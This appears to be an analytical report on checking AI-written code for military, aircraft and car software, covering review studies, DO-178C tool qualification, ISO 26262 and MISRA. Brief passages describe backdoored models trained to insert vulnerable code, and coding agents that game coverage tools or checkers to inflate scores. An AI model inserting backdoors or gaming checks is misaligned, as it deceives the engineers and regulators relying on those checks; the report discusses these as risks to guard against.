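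The team adds the name and version of the model to the package. The official who decides whether to authorise the system must consider the evidence and the remaining risks. The instruction also requires means of rollback and recovery, and continued monitoring for vulnerabilities after installation.

If the agent also confused feet with metres in the tests, the faulty planner could pass them. The human reviewer might then be the last person able to catch the error before the drone flies.

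### How many faults reviewers find

Human review is the weakest support for the rule. *Your Defense Code Is Already AI-Generated. Now What?* (Sandelin, 2026) describes a controlled study in which 30 professional developers reviewed a web application with seven known vulnerabilities. On average, they found 33% of the vulnerabilities. Nobody found all seven, and one in five developers found none.

Sandelin, who works on AI at a NATO agency, adds that telling reviewers to concentrate on security improved detection by a factor of eight. This figure probably comes from a different experiment than the 33% figure, since eight times 33% is more than 100%. The eightfold improvement still supports the Pentagon's demand that reviewers look explicitly for security flaws. AI models also seem to find more flaws when told to look for them, as Sun and colleagues saw when they asked models to review their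 own code.

Other researchers have studied whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), an AI label made no difference to reviewers' ratings of the code or of its author's competence. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment that labelled some passages as AI-written, although people had written all of the code. Reviewers spent longer on the labelled passages but didn't examine them more thoroughly. Classing code as "unverified input" may therefore do little by itself to make reviewers more careful.

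Reviewers may also rely too much on the AI. Sandelin cites a review of 74 studies in fields including aviation, healthcare and military operations, which found that human oversight gets worse once an automated system has offered an answer. According to Sandelin, a developer who sees plausible code checks only whether it looks wrong, rather than whether it is correct.

Experiments on writing code with AI found similar overconfidence. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) recounts an earlier study in which developers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe their code was secure. In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), 44 professional developers did security-related programming tasks with and without GitHub's Copilot. Copilot helped them produce code that worked, but nobody wrote a fully secure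 program either way. Many didn't realise their programs weren't fully secure, even though they knew the researchers would assess security. These findings matter for review because the instruction lets the developer who worked with the agent approve the change.

None of these experiments measured the share of dangerous faults in a current agent's code that a reviewer would find. The department could measure this by planting faults in a sample of changes and counting how many its reviewers catch.

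### What happens as the volume grows

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed one company as AI sped up its programmers. The share of pull requests that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share of changes merged into the company's code stayed almost the same, which the paper treats as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But this is a weak measure of quality, because changes with unnoticed flaws also get merged.

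The pattern is less clear in open-source projects for AI research. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for those with signs of AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted by contributor instead of by pull request. Contributors who submitted exceptionally large numbers of changes had the least oversight, and their review rate fell below 30%. People also wrote fewer comments per line of code over time, which suggests they were reading less closely.

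The Pentagon's rule would require some human review of every safety-critical change. Reviewers could still approve changes after a quick glance, because the instruction sets no minimum review time and no limit on how many changes one person may approve.

### Grading changes by risk and helping reviewers with tools

The usual reply is that people needn't read every change equally closely. A team with 250 hours a month to review 1,000 changes could spend 15 minutes on each. If 50 of the changes affect critical functions, the team could instead spend three hours on each of those and about six minutes on each of the others, relying mainly on automated checks for the latter.

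Grading fails if a dangerous change gets a low grade. A routine that converts feet to metres might look harmless in a reporting tool, but the drone's route planner could use it too. The team has to grade a change by everything that depends on the changed code, which takes reliable links between functions and requirements. The team also shouldn't let the agent choose the grade, because an agent that misunderstands the code may also misjudge the risk.

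AI reviewers can take over part of the work. In small experiments for *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), Claude reviewed five short functions, each with one planted textbook bug, and found every bug in every run. When finding a bug required knowing the program's purpose, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. An AI reviewer might therefore miss the confusion between feet and metres unless the specification states the unit. A reviewer with the same blind spots as the code's author adds little, so Sandelin recommends using a different model to check the code.

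*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers given AI-written reviews found more minor faults, but no more serious ones, and saved no time. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 78% of developers thought AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% thought it had made them faster. But the survey found no sign that using AI for review removed the difficulties caused by a growing volume of code. The controlled study is better evidence on serious faults, because survey respondents can't report faults they missed.

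The best use of these tools may be to remove textbook mistakes before a person reviews the code. The reviewer can then spend their time checking whether the planner uses the right map, units and rules for closed airspace.

### Why the record has to be made at the time of writing

Sandelin objects mainly to defence organisations that want to ban AI-written code. A person and a model can write identical functions, so inspection cannot reliably show afterwards which one wrote the code, and a ban is unenforceable. Sandelin expects developers to keep using AI because it helps them finish more work, and says a ban would only make them hide it.

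The Pentagon's instruction, published six months after the article, encourages the use of AI. But the objection still partly applies, because paragraph 3.6 imposes special duties on AI-generated code and nobody can check later whether a developer declared all of it. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traceable AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of its study period. The true share could be much higher, since developers can paste in chatbot code without leaving a trace.

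The coding tool can solve part of this problem by making a record as it generates the code. For the drone, the tool could log the model, its version, the time and the 60 lines it wrote, then attach the log to the change. Sandelin cites research showing why such a record could matter. In one experiment, contaminating 160 of 80,000 training files was enough to make a model insert backdoors (hidden ways for an attacker to get in), and standard detection tools missed them. Anthropic trained a model to write secure code until the calendar year changed and vulnerable code afterwards.

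If the department learned in 2028 that someone had tampered with a version of a model in this way, it could use the logs to find and recheck every change made with that version. Without the logs, it would have to suspect all its recent code. The logs would also let it compare how often AI-assisted and human changes cause failures.

Officials can't tell from a log whether the code is good, or conclude from a missing log that a person wrote it. They can compare a project's records with the logs of approved AI services, but not with those of a chatbot that a developer used secretly. The records may also omit AI use in outside components. For example, the volunteers who maintain the geometry library may use AI without recording it, and the SBOM would list only the library. The instruction does require teams to examine how an open-source project reviews contributions and handles security, which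 is useful whoever wrote the code. Sandelin accepts that the records will be imperfect, but argues that they are worth having because they narrow the search.

### Whether the department follows its AI guidelines

There is little evidence yet on compliance with the instruction because it is so new. The closest evidence concerns Responsible AI, the department's older guidelines for safe and trustworthy AI systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (October 14, 2026) that the department had trouble coordinating and staffing its Responsible AI work.

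GAO surveyed ten parts of the department in the summer of 2025, asking each about one use of AI. Four said none of the requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI principles, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Four had not identified operational risks, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. But nine of the ten had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to do so.

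The council that coordinates this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. It has since met again but still has no charter, so GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again", according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the responsible office had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026. In April, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 implementation plan were incomplete. The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to write a charter and deal with the staffing problem.

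GAO warns that ten cases can't represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February. The survey also took place a year before the new instruction, and a different office runs the Responsible AI programme. Even so, the findings give some reason to doubt that teams will keep careful records of AI-written code unless someone has the time and authority to check them.

Even a diligent team may not get the information it needs from suppliers. According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force respondent told GAO that industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics.

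### A supplier's power to change its model

In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny. The argument would apply to any supplier that can alter a model after the department has approved it. It is strongest for a model that runs inside a military system, where an alteration could change how the system behaves during a mission. A supplier that alters a coding model can't change the drone planner already in service, but it can affect the next code the model writes. The department therefore needs fixed versions that a supplier can't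 change without the department's knowledge. Otherwise, the record could show the same model version for two code changes written by different models.

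## Aircraft software and the rules for trusting a tool

The Pentagon's instruction requires a human to check AI-generated code, but sets no criteria for trusting a tool enough to let it replace a check. Civil aviation has had such criteria for more than thirty years. The current version is in DO-178C, the standard for software on board aircraft, which the US standards body RTCA and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, published jointly in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) accept DO-178C as a way to comply with their regulations. A company may propose another method, but must convince the regulator that it is as good.

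### Five levels of evidence

An aircraft maker first works out how each system could fail and how bad the result would be. The software then gets a level from A to E, based on the worst effect its failure could have. Each level has a list of objectives, which are things the developer must show, such as that the code matches the design. Some objectives require independence, meaning someone other than the author does the checking.

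| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing independence | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: many deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition within each decision |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
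| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 | No coverage target |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires independence for twelve more. The largest jump is between D and C. At level D, the developer has to test the software against its main requirements, but nobody has to review the source code, so an airline could fly with AI-written software that no person had read.

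DO-178C also requires traceability in both directions. For level A, the links run through system requirements, high-level and low-level software requirements, and source code (Zietsman, 2026, *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*). Code that no requirement calls for counts against the developer even if it works correctly. If a coding agent adds a useful function that nobody requested, the team must remove or justify it.

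### Four tests for one line of logic

The most demanding coverage target, for level A, is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Take a simplified rule for ground spoilers, the panels that rise from the wings after landing to press the wheels onto the runway. The software lets them extend if the left wheels carry weight (A) and the right wheels carry weight (B), or if the wheels are turning fast (C). In code, that is "(A and B) or C". Four tests are enough:

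| Test | A: weight on left wheels | B: weight on right wheels | C: wheels turning fast | Spoilers may extend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the result changes. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Trying every combination would take eight tests. With ten conditions, MC/DC can take as few as 11 tests, compared with 1,024 for every combination. Level B requires only that the decision be true in one test and false in another, so tests 1 and 2 would be enough and C could remain untested.

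Full coverage still doesn't prove that the code is right. Suppose a coding agent misplaces the brackets and writes "A and (B or C)". All four tests pass and achieve full MC/DC on the faulty code. But if the aircraft touches down on its right wheels first, with the wheels turning fast, the spoilers stay down. A test with A false and the other two true would reveal the mistake.

DO-178C reduces this risk by requiring developers to base their tests on the requirements, then measure coverage to find code the tests missed. An agent with access to the code and the coverage tool can instead start from coverage, adding tests until the tool shows 100%. If it also takes the expected results from the code, the tests will confirm whatever the code does.

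### One failure in a billion hours

Aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours applies to the aircraft's systems, not to their software alone. Regulators derived it from accident history. Serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them came from failures in aircraft systems, so system failures caused about one serious accident in ten million hours. Regulators then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives a limit of one in a billion hours for each.

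Engineers can calculate such rates for hardware that fails at random. If two independent computers each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if both run the same faulty program, the same input can stop them together. No practical amount of testing can show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours, so DO-178C doesn't assign failure rates to software. Developers instead show that they followed a strict process and produced evidence for each objective. A company could not get a coding agent's work approved for level A by showing that the agent rarely makes mistakes.

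Levy and Perl repeat a claim that no commercial aircraft crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under this standard. The claim depends on what counts as a failure. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor. The software met its specification, but the specification was unsafe. The safety record is therefore better evidence for aviation's verification than for its validation, and it doesn't show how well the process works when an AI writes the code.

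### Design decisions that nobody requested

The spoiler rule doesn't cover a wheel-speed sensor that stops reporting, so whoever writes the code has to decide what happens. Suppose an agent has the software keep the last reading until a new one arrives, which is harmless in many programs. If the sensor failed during take-off, the software would treat the wheels as turning fast for the rest of the flight. C would stay true, so the rule would let the spoilers extend in the air. A real aircraft would have other safeguards, but the software would have disabled this one.

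The agent could instead add a timeout that treats the wheels as stopped after half a second without a reading. But a sensor fault during landing might then keep the spoilers down when the pilots need them. Choosing between these options means comparing two hazards, which an agent can't do from the software requirements alone.

DO-178C calls such a decision a derived requirement because it comes from the design, not from a higher-level requirement. The developer must record it and send it to the people responsible for the aircraft's safety assessment, who might accept the timeout, change its length or ask for a second sensor. EASA and FAA's *SW&AEH Task Force "Abstraction Layer"* (2023) restates the aims behind DO-178C as twenty general criteria. It appears to cover the same decisions under the name "emerging functionality". It requires developers to record a reason for each one and agree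 it with the safety assessors.

Human programmers also forget to report such decisions, but an agent can make dozens of them in a few minutes, including default values, retry limits and rounding rules. Traceability may not reveal them, because the half-second timeout could be in a function with a valid link to the spoiler requirement. A team can ask the agent to list its decisions and have an engineer search the code for numbers that appear in no requirement. The engineer should also supply the reason for each decision instead of copying the agent's explanation.

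### When a tool needs qualification

Tool qualification means showing that a development tool is trustworthy enough for a team to skip or reduce a check on its output. A tool needs qualification only if the team uses it to drop, reduce or automate a step that DO-178C requires, without verifying the tool's output. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes the same test as whether the team relies on a tool's output without full manual verification. A team that checks everything a tool produces can therefore use any tool without qualifying it.

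If the rule applies, DO-178C uses three criteria to assign one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A companion standard, DO-330, sets out the evidence required for each level.

| Criterion | Software level A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool's output becomes part of the aircraft software, so the tool could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
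| 2. The tool could miss an error, and the team also uses its result to justify cutting a different step | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| 3. The tool could miss an error, but the team cuts no other step | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

For TQL-1, the toolmaker has to produce about as much evidence for the tool as for level A software, including its requirements, design, code and tests. Some conventional tools can meet this standard. Ansys's SCADE code generator, which translates diagrams with a precisely defined meaning into C code, is qualified to TQL-1. For TQL-5, the team using the tool mainly has to define what it should do and show that it works that way in their own setting, without examining how it works inside.

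### A language model in three jobs

In the first job, a language model drafts the spoiler code and the team then carries out every check that DO-178C requires, so the model needs no qualification. It could insert an error, as criterion 1 describes, but the criteria matter only if the team skips a check. The model may save programmers time, but it doesn't reduce the amount of verification.

In the second job, the model writes the tests. It again needs no qualification if an engineer compares each test with the requirement and checks both the expected and actual results. If the team runs the tests without reviewing them, the model could cause an error to be missed, so criterion 3 applies and the model needs TQL-5. If the team also reduces its code review because the tests look thorough, criterion 2 applies and the model needs TQL-4 for software at levels A and B.

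In the third job, the model replaces the engineer who compares the code with its low-level requirements. The model needs qualification, because the only way to verify a report of "no errors found" is to repeat the review. If the model replaces only that review, TQL-5 is enough, even for level A software. If the team also uses the result to justify less testing, the model needs TQL-4 at levels A and B.

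Even at TQL-5, the team would have to state what the model detects and then demonstrate it. Engineers can thoroughly test a conventional analysis tool that has to find, for example, every variable that a program reads before giving it a value. A reviewing model would have to find every difference between the code and a requirement written in English. A test could measure what share it finds, but a tool that misses a quarter of the flaws, as GPT-6 Astra did in Sun and colleagues' experiment, is a poor replacement for a required review.

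The comparison is a little unfair to the model, because human reviewers also miss many flaws and don't have to pass such a test. DO-178C accounts for human error by requiring several overlapping checks. If three checks each miss 40% of the errors, and the misses are independent, only 6.4% of the errors get past all three. If one model carries out all three checks and misses the same errors each time, 40% still get through.

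A team that wanted to skip the checks on AI-written level A code would need to qualify the model at TQL-1, which seems out of reach for a large language model. Nobody can trace a requirement to particular weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Measuring test coverage doesn't help either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage of a neural network, because every input exercises all its neurons to some degree. They are discussing networks on board aircraft, but a coding model presents much the same problem.

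Frequent updates make all forms of qualification harder. According to Zietsman, a team can reuse a qualified tool without further work if the tool, its setting and its intended use stay the same. If the tool changes, the team must analyse the effects and repeat any part of the qualification that they undermine. A customer can't do that analysis for a vendor's new model without knowing what the vendor changed. Running a fixed copy of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, would avoid surprise updates. Turning off random sampling would also make its output more repeatable, but neither step would show that the output is correct.

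A more practical arrangement is to have an unqualified model write the draft and a smaller qualified tool check it. For example, a model can write tests while a qualified tool measures their coverage. Another companion standard, DO-333, also allows mathematical proof to replace some tests. An engineer still has to decide whether the requirement, the test and the proof describe what the aircraft needs.

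### What the regulators have said about AI-written code

As of early December 2026, neither the FAA nor EASA seems to have published a rule specifically for AI-written aircraft software, but both have taken positions that cover it.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, says that the agency's existing documents were not written with AI in mind but are general enough to apply to it. Companies remain responsible for their products and for showing compliance "regardless of how those artifacts are created". The agency also wants people to treat AI as a tool and not as a colleague, because describing it in human terms can obscure who is responsible. On that view, a company could not name a model as the responsible author or reviewer of code.

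The roadmap gives high priority to research on language models for software development, testing and traceability. The FAA thinks such models might do this work more reliably than people, but warns that they can invent material or fail to meet some criteria. It also planned a policy statement asking companies to disclose early any plans to use AI in an aircraft system or to prepare documents. A draft was due in late 2024, but it is unclear whether the agency issued the statement. The FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no drafts in late September 2026. A July policy from the FAA's parent, the Department of Transportation, doesn't cover AI that regulated companies use or develop, according to DOT (2026).

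EASA's clearest statement on AI-based tools is in a paper for a September conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities. EASA (2026) applies the existing principle to them: a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If a company relies on the output in safety-related work without that verification, it should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. The paper doesn't explain how to qualify a language model. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists "Trustworthy AI tools" as a separate strand of EASA's plans for 2024 to 2027, so more detailed guidance may follow.

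Other standards bodies are working on the same question. According to ELISA's *AI-based Tooling* (2026), workshop slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, the draft international standard ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools. At the same workshop, Charrier (2026), in *AI-Based Tooling*, asked whether an AI tool could ever earn certification credit without a human, given that its results are probabilistic.

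### The separate rules for machine learning on board

Most of the new aviation rules on AI concern neural networks that run inside an aircraft or an air traffic system, not programs that an AI wrote. The main standard will be ED-324, which SAE International, a US-based standards body, will publish as ARP6983. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, after the first ballot drew about 1,800 comments. That date has passed, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of December 31, 2026, and supporting reports planned for mid-2027.

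The first edition will cover only networks that learn from labelled examples before installation and don't change afterwards. It will also exclude software at levels A and B. It wouldn't apply to a spoiler program written by a coding agent, because the finished program contains no neural network and DO-178C already covers it.

EASA published its first proposal, which covers general rules, in November 2025, and comments closed the following March. By September it had yet to publish its responses or a planned second proposal for particular areas of aviation, according to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. Meanwhile, EASA will consider individual applications, but not for networks at level A or B, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues.

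The FAA has started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, an avionics maker, on how to show that a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes meets the regulations. Collins chose a level D function that only advises the pilot, so that both sides could work out the new kinds of evidence at low risk. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, also report that the FAA thinks ED-324 emphasizes the development process too much and the finished network too little. The agency wants measurements of the network, such as its expected error and how much small input changes affect its output.

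### Whether the existing rules suit an AI author

The best argument for leaving DO-178C unchanged is that it is already designed to catch the author's mistakes. Its objectives cover the requirements, the code, the tests and the links between them, all of which engineers can examine without knowing who wrote them. A separate standard would also face the difficulty of defining which code counts as AI-written, as would separate rules for banks.

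One objection is that the cost of verification could cancel the gain. Suppose a project spends 20% of its budget on writing code and 80% on requirements, reviews, tests and records. If an agent cuts the cost of writing code by four-fifths, the project saves 16% of its budget. But if the other work takes engineers 20% more time because the code is unfamiliar and full of undeclared decisions, that adds 16% back. These figures are invented, but they show why companies want AI to help with requirements and tests as well as code. *Enabling Digital Transformation in Aerospace* (2026), for example, describes using fine-tuned language models to generate high-level and low-level requirements. Some companies found the standards burdensome even before coding agents became common, though EASA and the FAA call that feedback anecdotal.

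High verification costs don't justify dropping the checks on level A software. They may mean that coding agents save less money on flight controls than on a website, but that is acceptable if the alternative is an aircraft with less evidence that it is safe. The savings could be larger at level D, where the developer has fewer objectives to meet.

The more serious objection is that some of the evidence is informative only if people produced it in the usual order. SAE International and EUROCAE describe conventional aircraft software as designed "by humans for humans", in contrast to machine learning. AI-written code doesn't fit neatly into either category, because people can read it but didn't make the design decisions. Charrier lists working out what existing code is meant to do, and writing requirements for it, among the benefits of AI tools. This can help engineers understand old software,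 but if a model writes a requirement from code with a misplaced bracket, the requirement may contain the same mistake, and the code, tests and links will all be consistent with it.

DO-178C already partly answers this by requiring independence, which EASA and FAA explain as a way to avoid errors when "the same person or tool" does a job and checks it. That wording seems to rule out using one model to both write and review the spoiler code. It is less clear whether two versions of a model, or two products built on the same model, count as different tools. Regulators could settle this without rewriting the standard, by stating which combinations count as independent and requiring an engineer to approve the requirements before an agent sees them.

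## Car software and checks the AI cannot skip

Car makers also have to decide how independent a check must be when an AI writes the code. Their safety standard, ISO 26262, gives safety-related functions an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D (the strictest). *Generation and Verification* (Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding assistant for such software. Amazon's cloud business and the German car-parts maker AUMOVIO tested the assistant on real projects.

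The assistant has separate tools to generate, edit and verify code. With most coding agents, the model decides when to check its work. AUMOVIO's engineers can also run "verify" at any time, on any code, including their own. Zinovyeva and colleagues argue that "a check the agent can skip is not a reliable check". Engineers can still skip this one, so a company that wants to make it compulsory has to put it in the build system and reject any code that fails.

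### What the checkers look for

Many of the rules for car software come from MISRA C, a set of guidelines for using the C programming language in critical systems. C allows some constructs that behave in ways programmers don't expect, and MISRA C restricts them.

For example, MISRA forbids comparing a signed number, which can be negative, with an unsigned one, which can't. Suppose engine software stores the coolant temperature as a signed number and compares it with an unsigned limit of 110 °C. C converts the temperature to an unsigned number before comparing, so on a typical 32-bit processor a reading of −10 °C becomes 4,294,967,286. The software then treats a cold engine as overheated and may cut its power. A static analyser can find this mistake because the code states the type of each number.

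Zinovyeva and colleagues scored code with simpler checkers, which search its text for patterns. The checkers' rules draw on MISRA and on AUTOSAR, an industry standard for structuring car software. They exclude any rule that requires following data through the program, so a good score doesn't establish MISRA compliance.

### Why the generated C code scored better

The researchers collected more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's production code, with the requirements each had to meet, and kept 822 for testing. They had three models write those functions again. They tested one of the models, Qwen3 32B, in its original form and in two versions fine-tuned on AUMOVIO's code. All three models date from 2025 or earlier. The table gives the average number of rule violations per function.

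| Author of the code | C: coding rules | C: architecture rules | C++: coding rules | C++: architecture rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
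| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, every model did better than the engineers whose code AUMOVIO had already shipped. Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to the checkers rather than better code. A C function often receives a pointer, which is the memory address of some data, and can crash if the address is empty. The generated functions check that the address isn't empty before using it. The engineers often leave this test out because another part of the program guarantees a valid address. The checkers can't detect that guarantee, so they count a missing test as a violation even when the code is safe.

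A model can therefore improve its score by adding redundant tests everywhere. On a car's small computers, those tests take up memory and make it harder to work out how long a function may run. In C++, where the rules depend more on AUMOVIO's own conventions, the engineers' code had the fewest violations.

The researchers based this explanation on reading samples of the output, and they didn't count how many violations it accounts for. They also don't report whether the generated code compiled, passed tests or met its requirements, so the study can't show that the code worked or that it was better.

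The models had a further advantage, because their prompts contained the rules that the checkers used for scoring. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) shows that this kind of advantage can make scores misleading. In 12 comparisons, giving models an analyser's feedback raised the share of their programs that worked and triggered no warnings from that analyser by 12 to 48 percentage points. On an independent security test, the models improved significantly in only two of the 12 comparisons.

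Nine AUMOVIO engineers also used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. "Verify" was narrowly the most-used tool, with four selections against three for each of the other two. One engineer said the code always followed the rules, and five said it did most of the time. The engineers were volunteers, and the researchers surveyed them but did not record actual use, so the pilot mainly shows that some engineers find a separate checking tool useful, including for code written by people.

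### Other tests of the coding rules

Umer (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models*, asked the free versions of five chatbots (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot) for a short C++ program that was "100% compliant" with MISRA. None of the programs complied, and the number of violations ranged from 13 for DeepSeek to 67 for Meta AI. However, DeepSeek's program didn't compile, and 12 of ChatGPT's 18 violations came from a single line of test data. One program per model is too few to rank the models. When Umer pointed out one violation to ChatGPT and quoted the rule, ChatGPT fixed the code.

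*Contract Based Verification of Non-functional Requirements for Embedded Automotive C Code* (2026) reports a preliminary experiment that tested model-written car software using a MISRA checker and other tools. One module failed because it broke required rules, but the checker also found violations in the human-written reference code. There seems to be no published MISRA test of the leading models of late 2026. Newer models may well follow the rules better, especially if an agent can run a checker and correct its code before submitting it.

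Even full MISRA compliance would leave many faults undetected. *The Illusion of Safety* (2026) compared C++ programs written by humans with ones written by Gemma, LLaMA and Qwen models. One static analyser flagged 33–46% of the AI programs and 45% of the human ones, and another flagged the human programs more often. But when the researchers ran the programs with tools that detect errors during execution, the tools found errors in 9.3% of the AI programs, 3.6 times the human rate. The static analysers were general ones, not MISRA checkers, but MISRA checkers also examine code without running it.

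### How ISO 26262 grades a tool

ISO 26262 assigns each use of a development tool a tool confidence level (TCL) based on two ratings. Tool impact is TI2 if an error in the tool could put a fault into the car's software or hide an existing one, and TI1 otherwise. Tool error detection reflects confidence that the team would prevent or detect the error, with TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for anything lower.

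| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification, but that doesn't mean it is trustworthy. According to *Tool Qualification for High Risk AI Applications* by Validas, a company that sells qualification services, TCL1 means that the team must check everything the tool produces. In aviation, a team may likewise use an unqualified tool if it fully verifies the output. For TCL2 and TCL3, itemis' *Tool Qualification* lists four qualification methods: evidence from past use, an assessment of how the toolmaker developed the tool, tests of the tool itself, and development of the tool to a safety standard. The choice of method depends on the TCL and the ASIL.

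*An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems* (Slotosch, 2025) proposes using AI tools for design, code, tests and reviews. Conventional tools would then check the results through static analysis and code coverage. Only a few human steps would remain. Slotosch, a co-founder of Validas, describes the idea as mainly theoretical.

Suppose a team uses such a toolchain to write the coolant check, and the requirement sets the limit at 110 °C. The code-writing model is TI2 because it can put a fault into the car. A tool's overall level depends on the error that is hardest to detect, so the team must list the possible errors and find a check for each. The grades below are illustrative.

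| Possible error in the model's code | Conventional tools plus the model's own tests | The same, plus an engineer who writes tests from the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Compares signed and unsigned numbers | TD1: the MISRA analyser finds it | TD1 |
| Contains a branch that no test runs | TD1: the coverage tool finds it | TD1 |
| Uses a limit of 120 °C | TD3: the model's tests also expect 120 °C | TD1: the engineer's tests expect 110 °C |
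| Result for the model | TCL3: needs qualification | TCL1: needs none |

The same model therefore needs qualification in one process but not the other. A toolchain with minimal human involvement needs its few human steps to catch errors that the conventional tools can't detect, such as the wrong limit.

Adding a check is often cheaper than qualifying a tool. In *ISO 26262* (2012), Slotosch, Wildmoser and colleagues analysed a real chain of 37 car-software tools, 11 of which needed qualification. Extra checks and restrictions, many as simple as inspecting a log file, reduced that number to one. The researchers also warned that two tools can fail together if they share a component. Two coding products that run on the same model have this problem.

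In *Applying AI to safety-critical product development*, Di Miscio and Saracino (2026) of NVIDIA apply the grading to an AI tool that reviews software requirements. They expect the tool to be TI2 and TD1, and so TCL1, because it can't edit the requirements and other checks should detect its errors. They rule out using its results as the only evidence that the requirements are adequate. They also want AI to be proven as a reviewer before it is used to generate anything. But if engineers come to rely on the tool and review requirements less carefully when it reports no problems, the TD1 grade is no longer justified, even though the tool hasn't changed.

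### Programs that fail together

A check is most useful when it fails on different cases from the thing it checks. Engineers have studied this through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and a majority vote decides the output. The method depends on the programs failing independently. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, the probability that at least two fail on the same input is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million.

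In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities worked separately from one specification to write 27 programs that decided when to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each program passed 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs. Six never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. But programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

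Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They used five coding tools, 23 models (including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6) and three programming languages. Of the 48 programs that passed the entry tests, 27 had no failures in a million inputs, a better record than the students'. The models may have had an advantage, since the original experiment is famous and could be in their training data.

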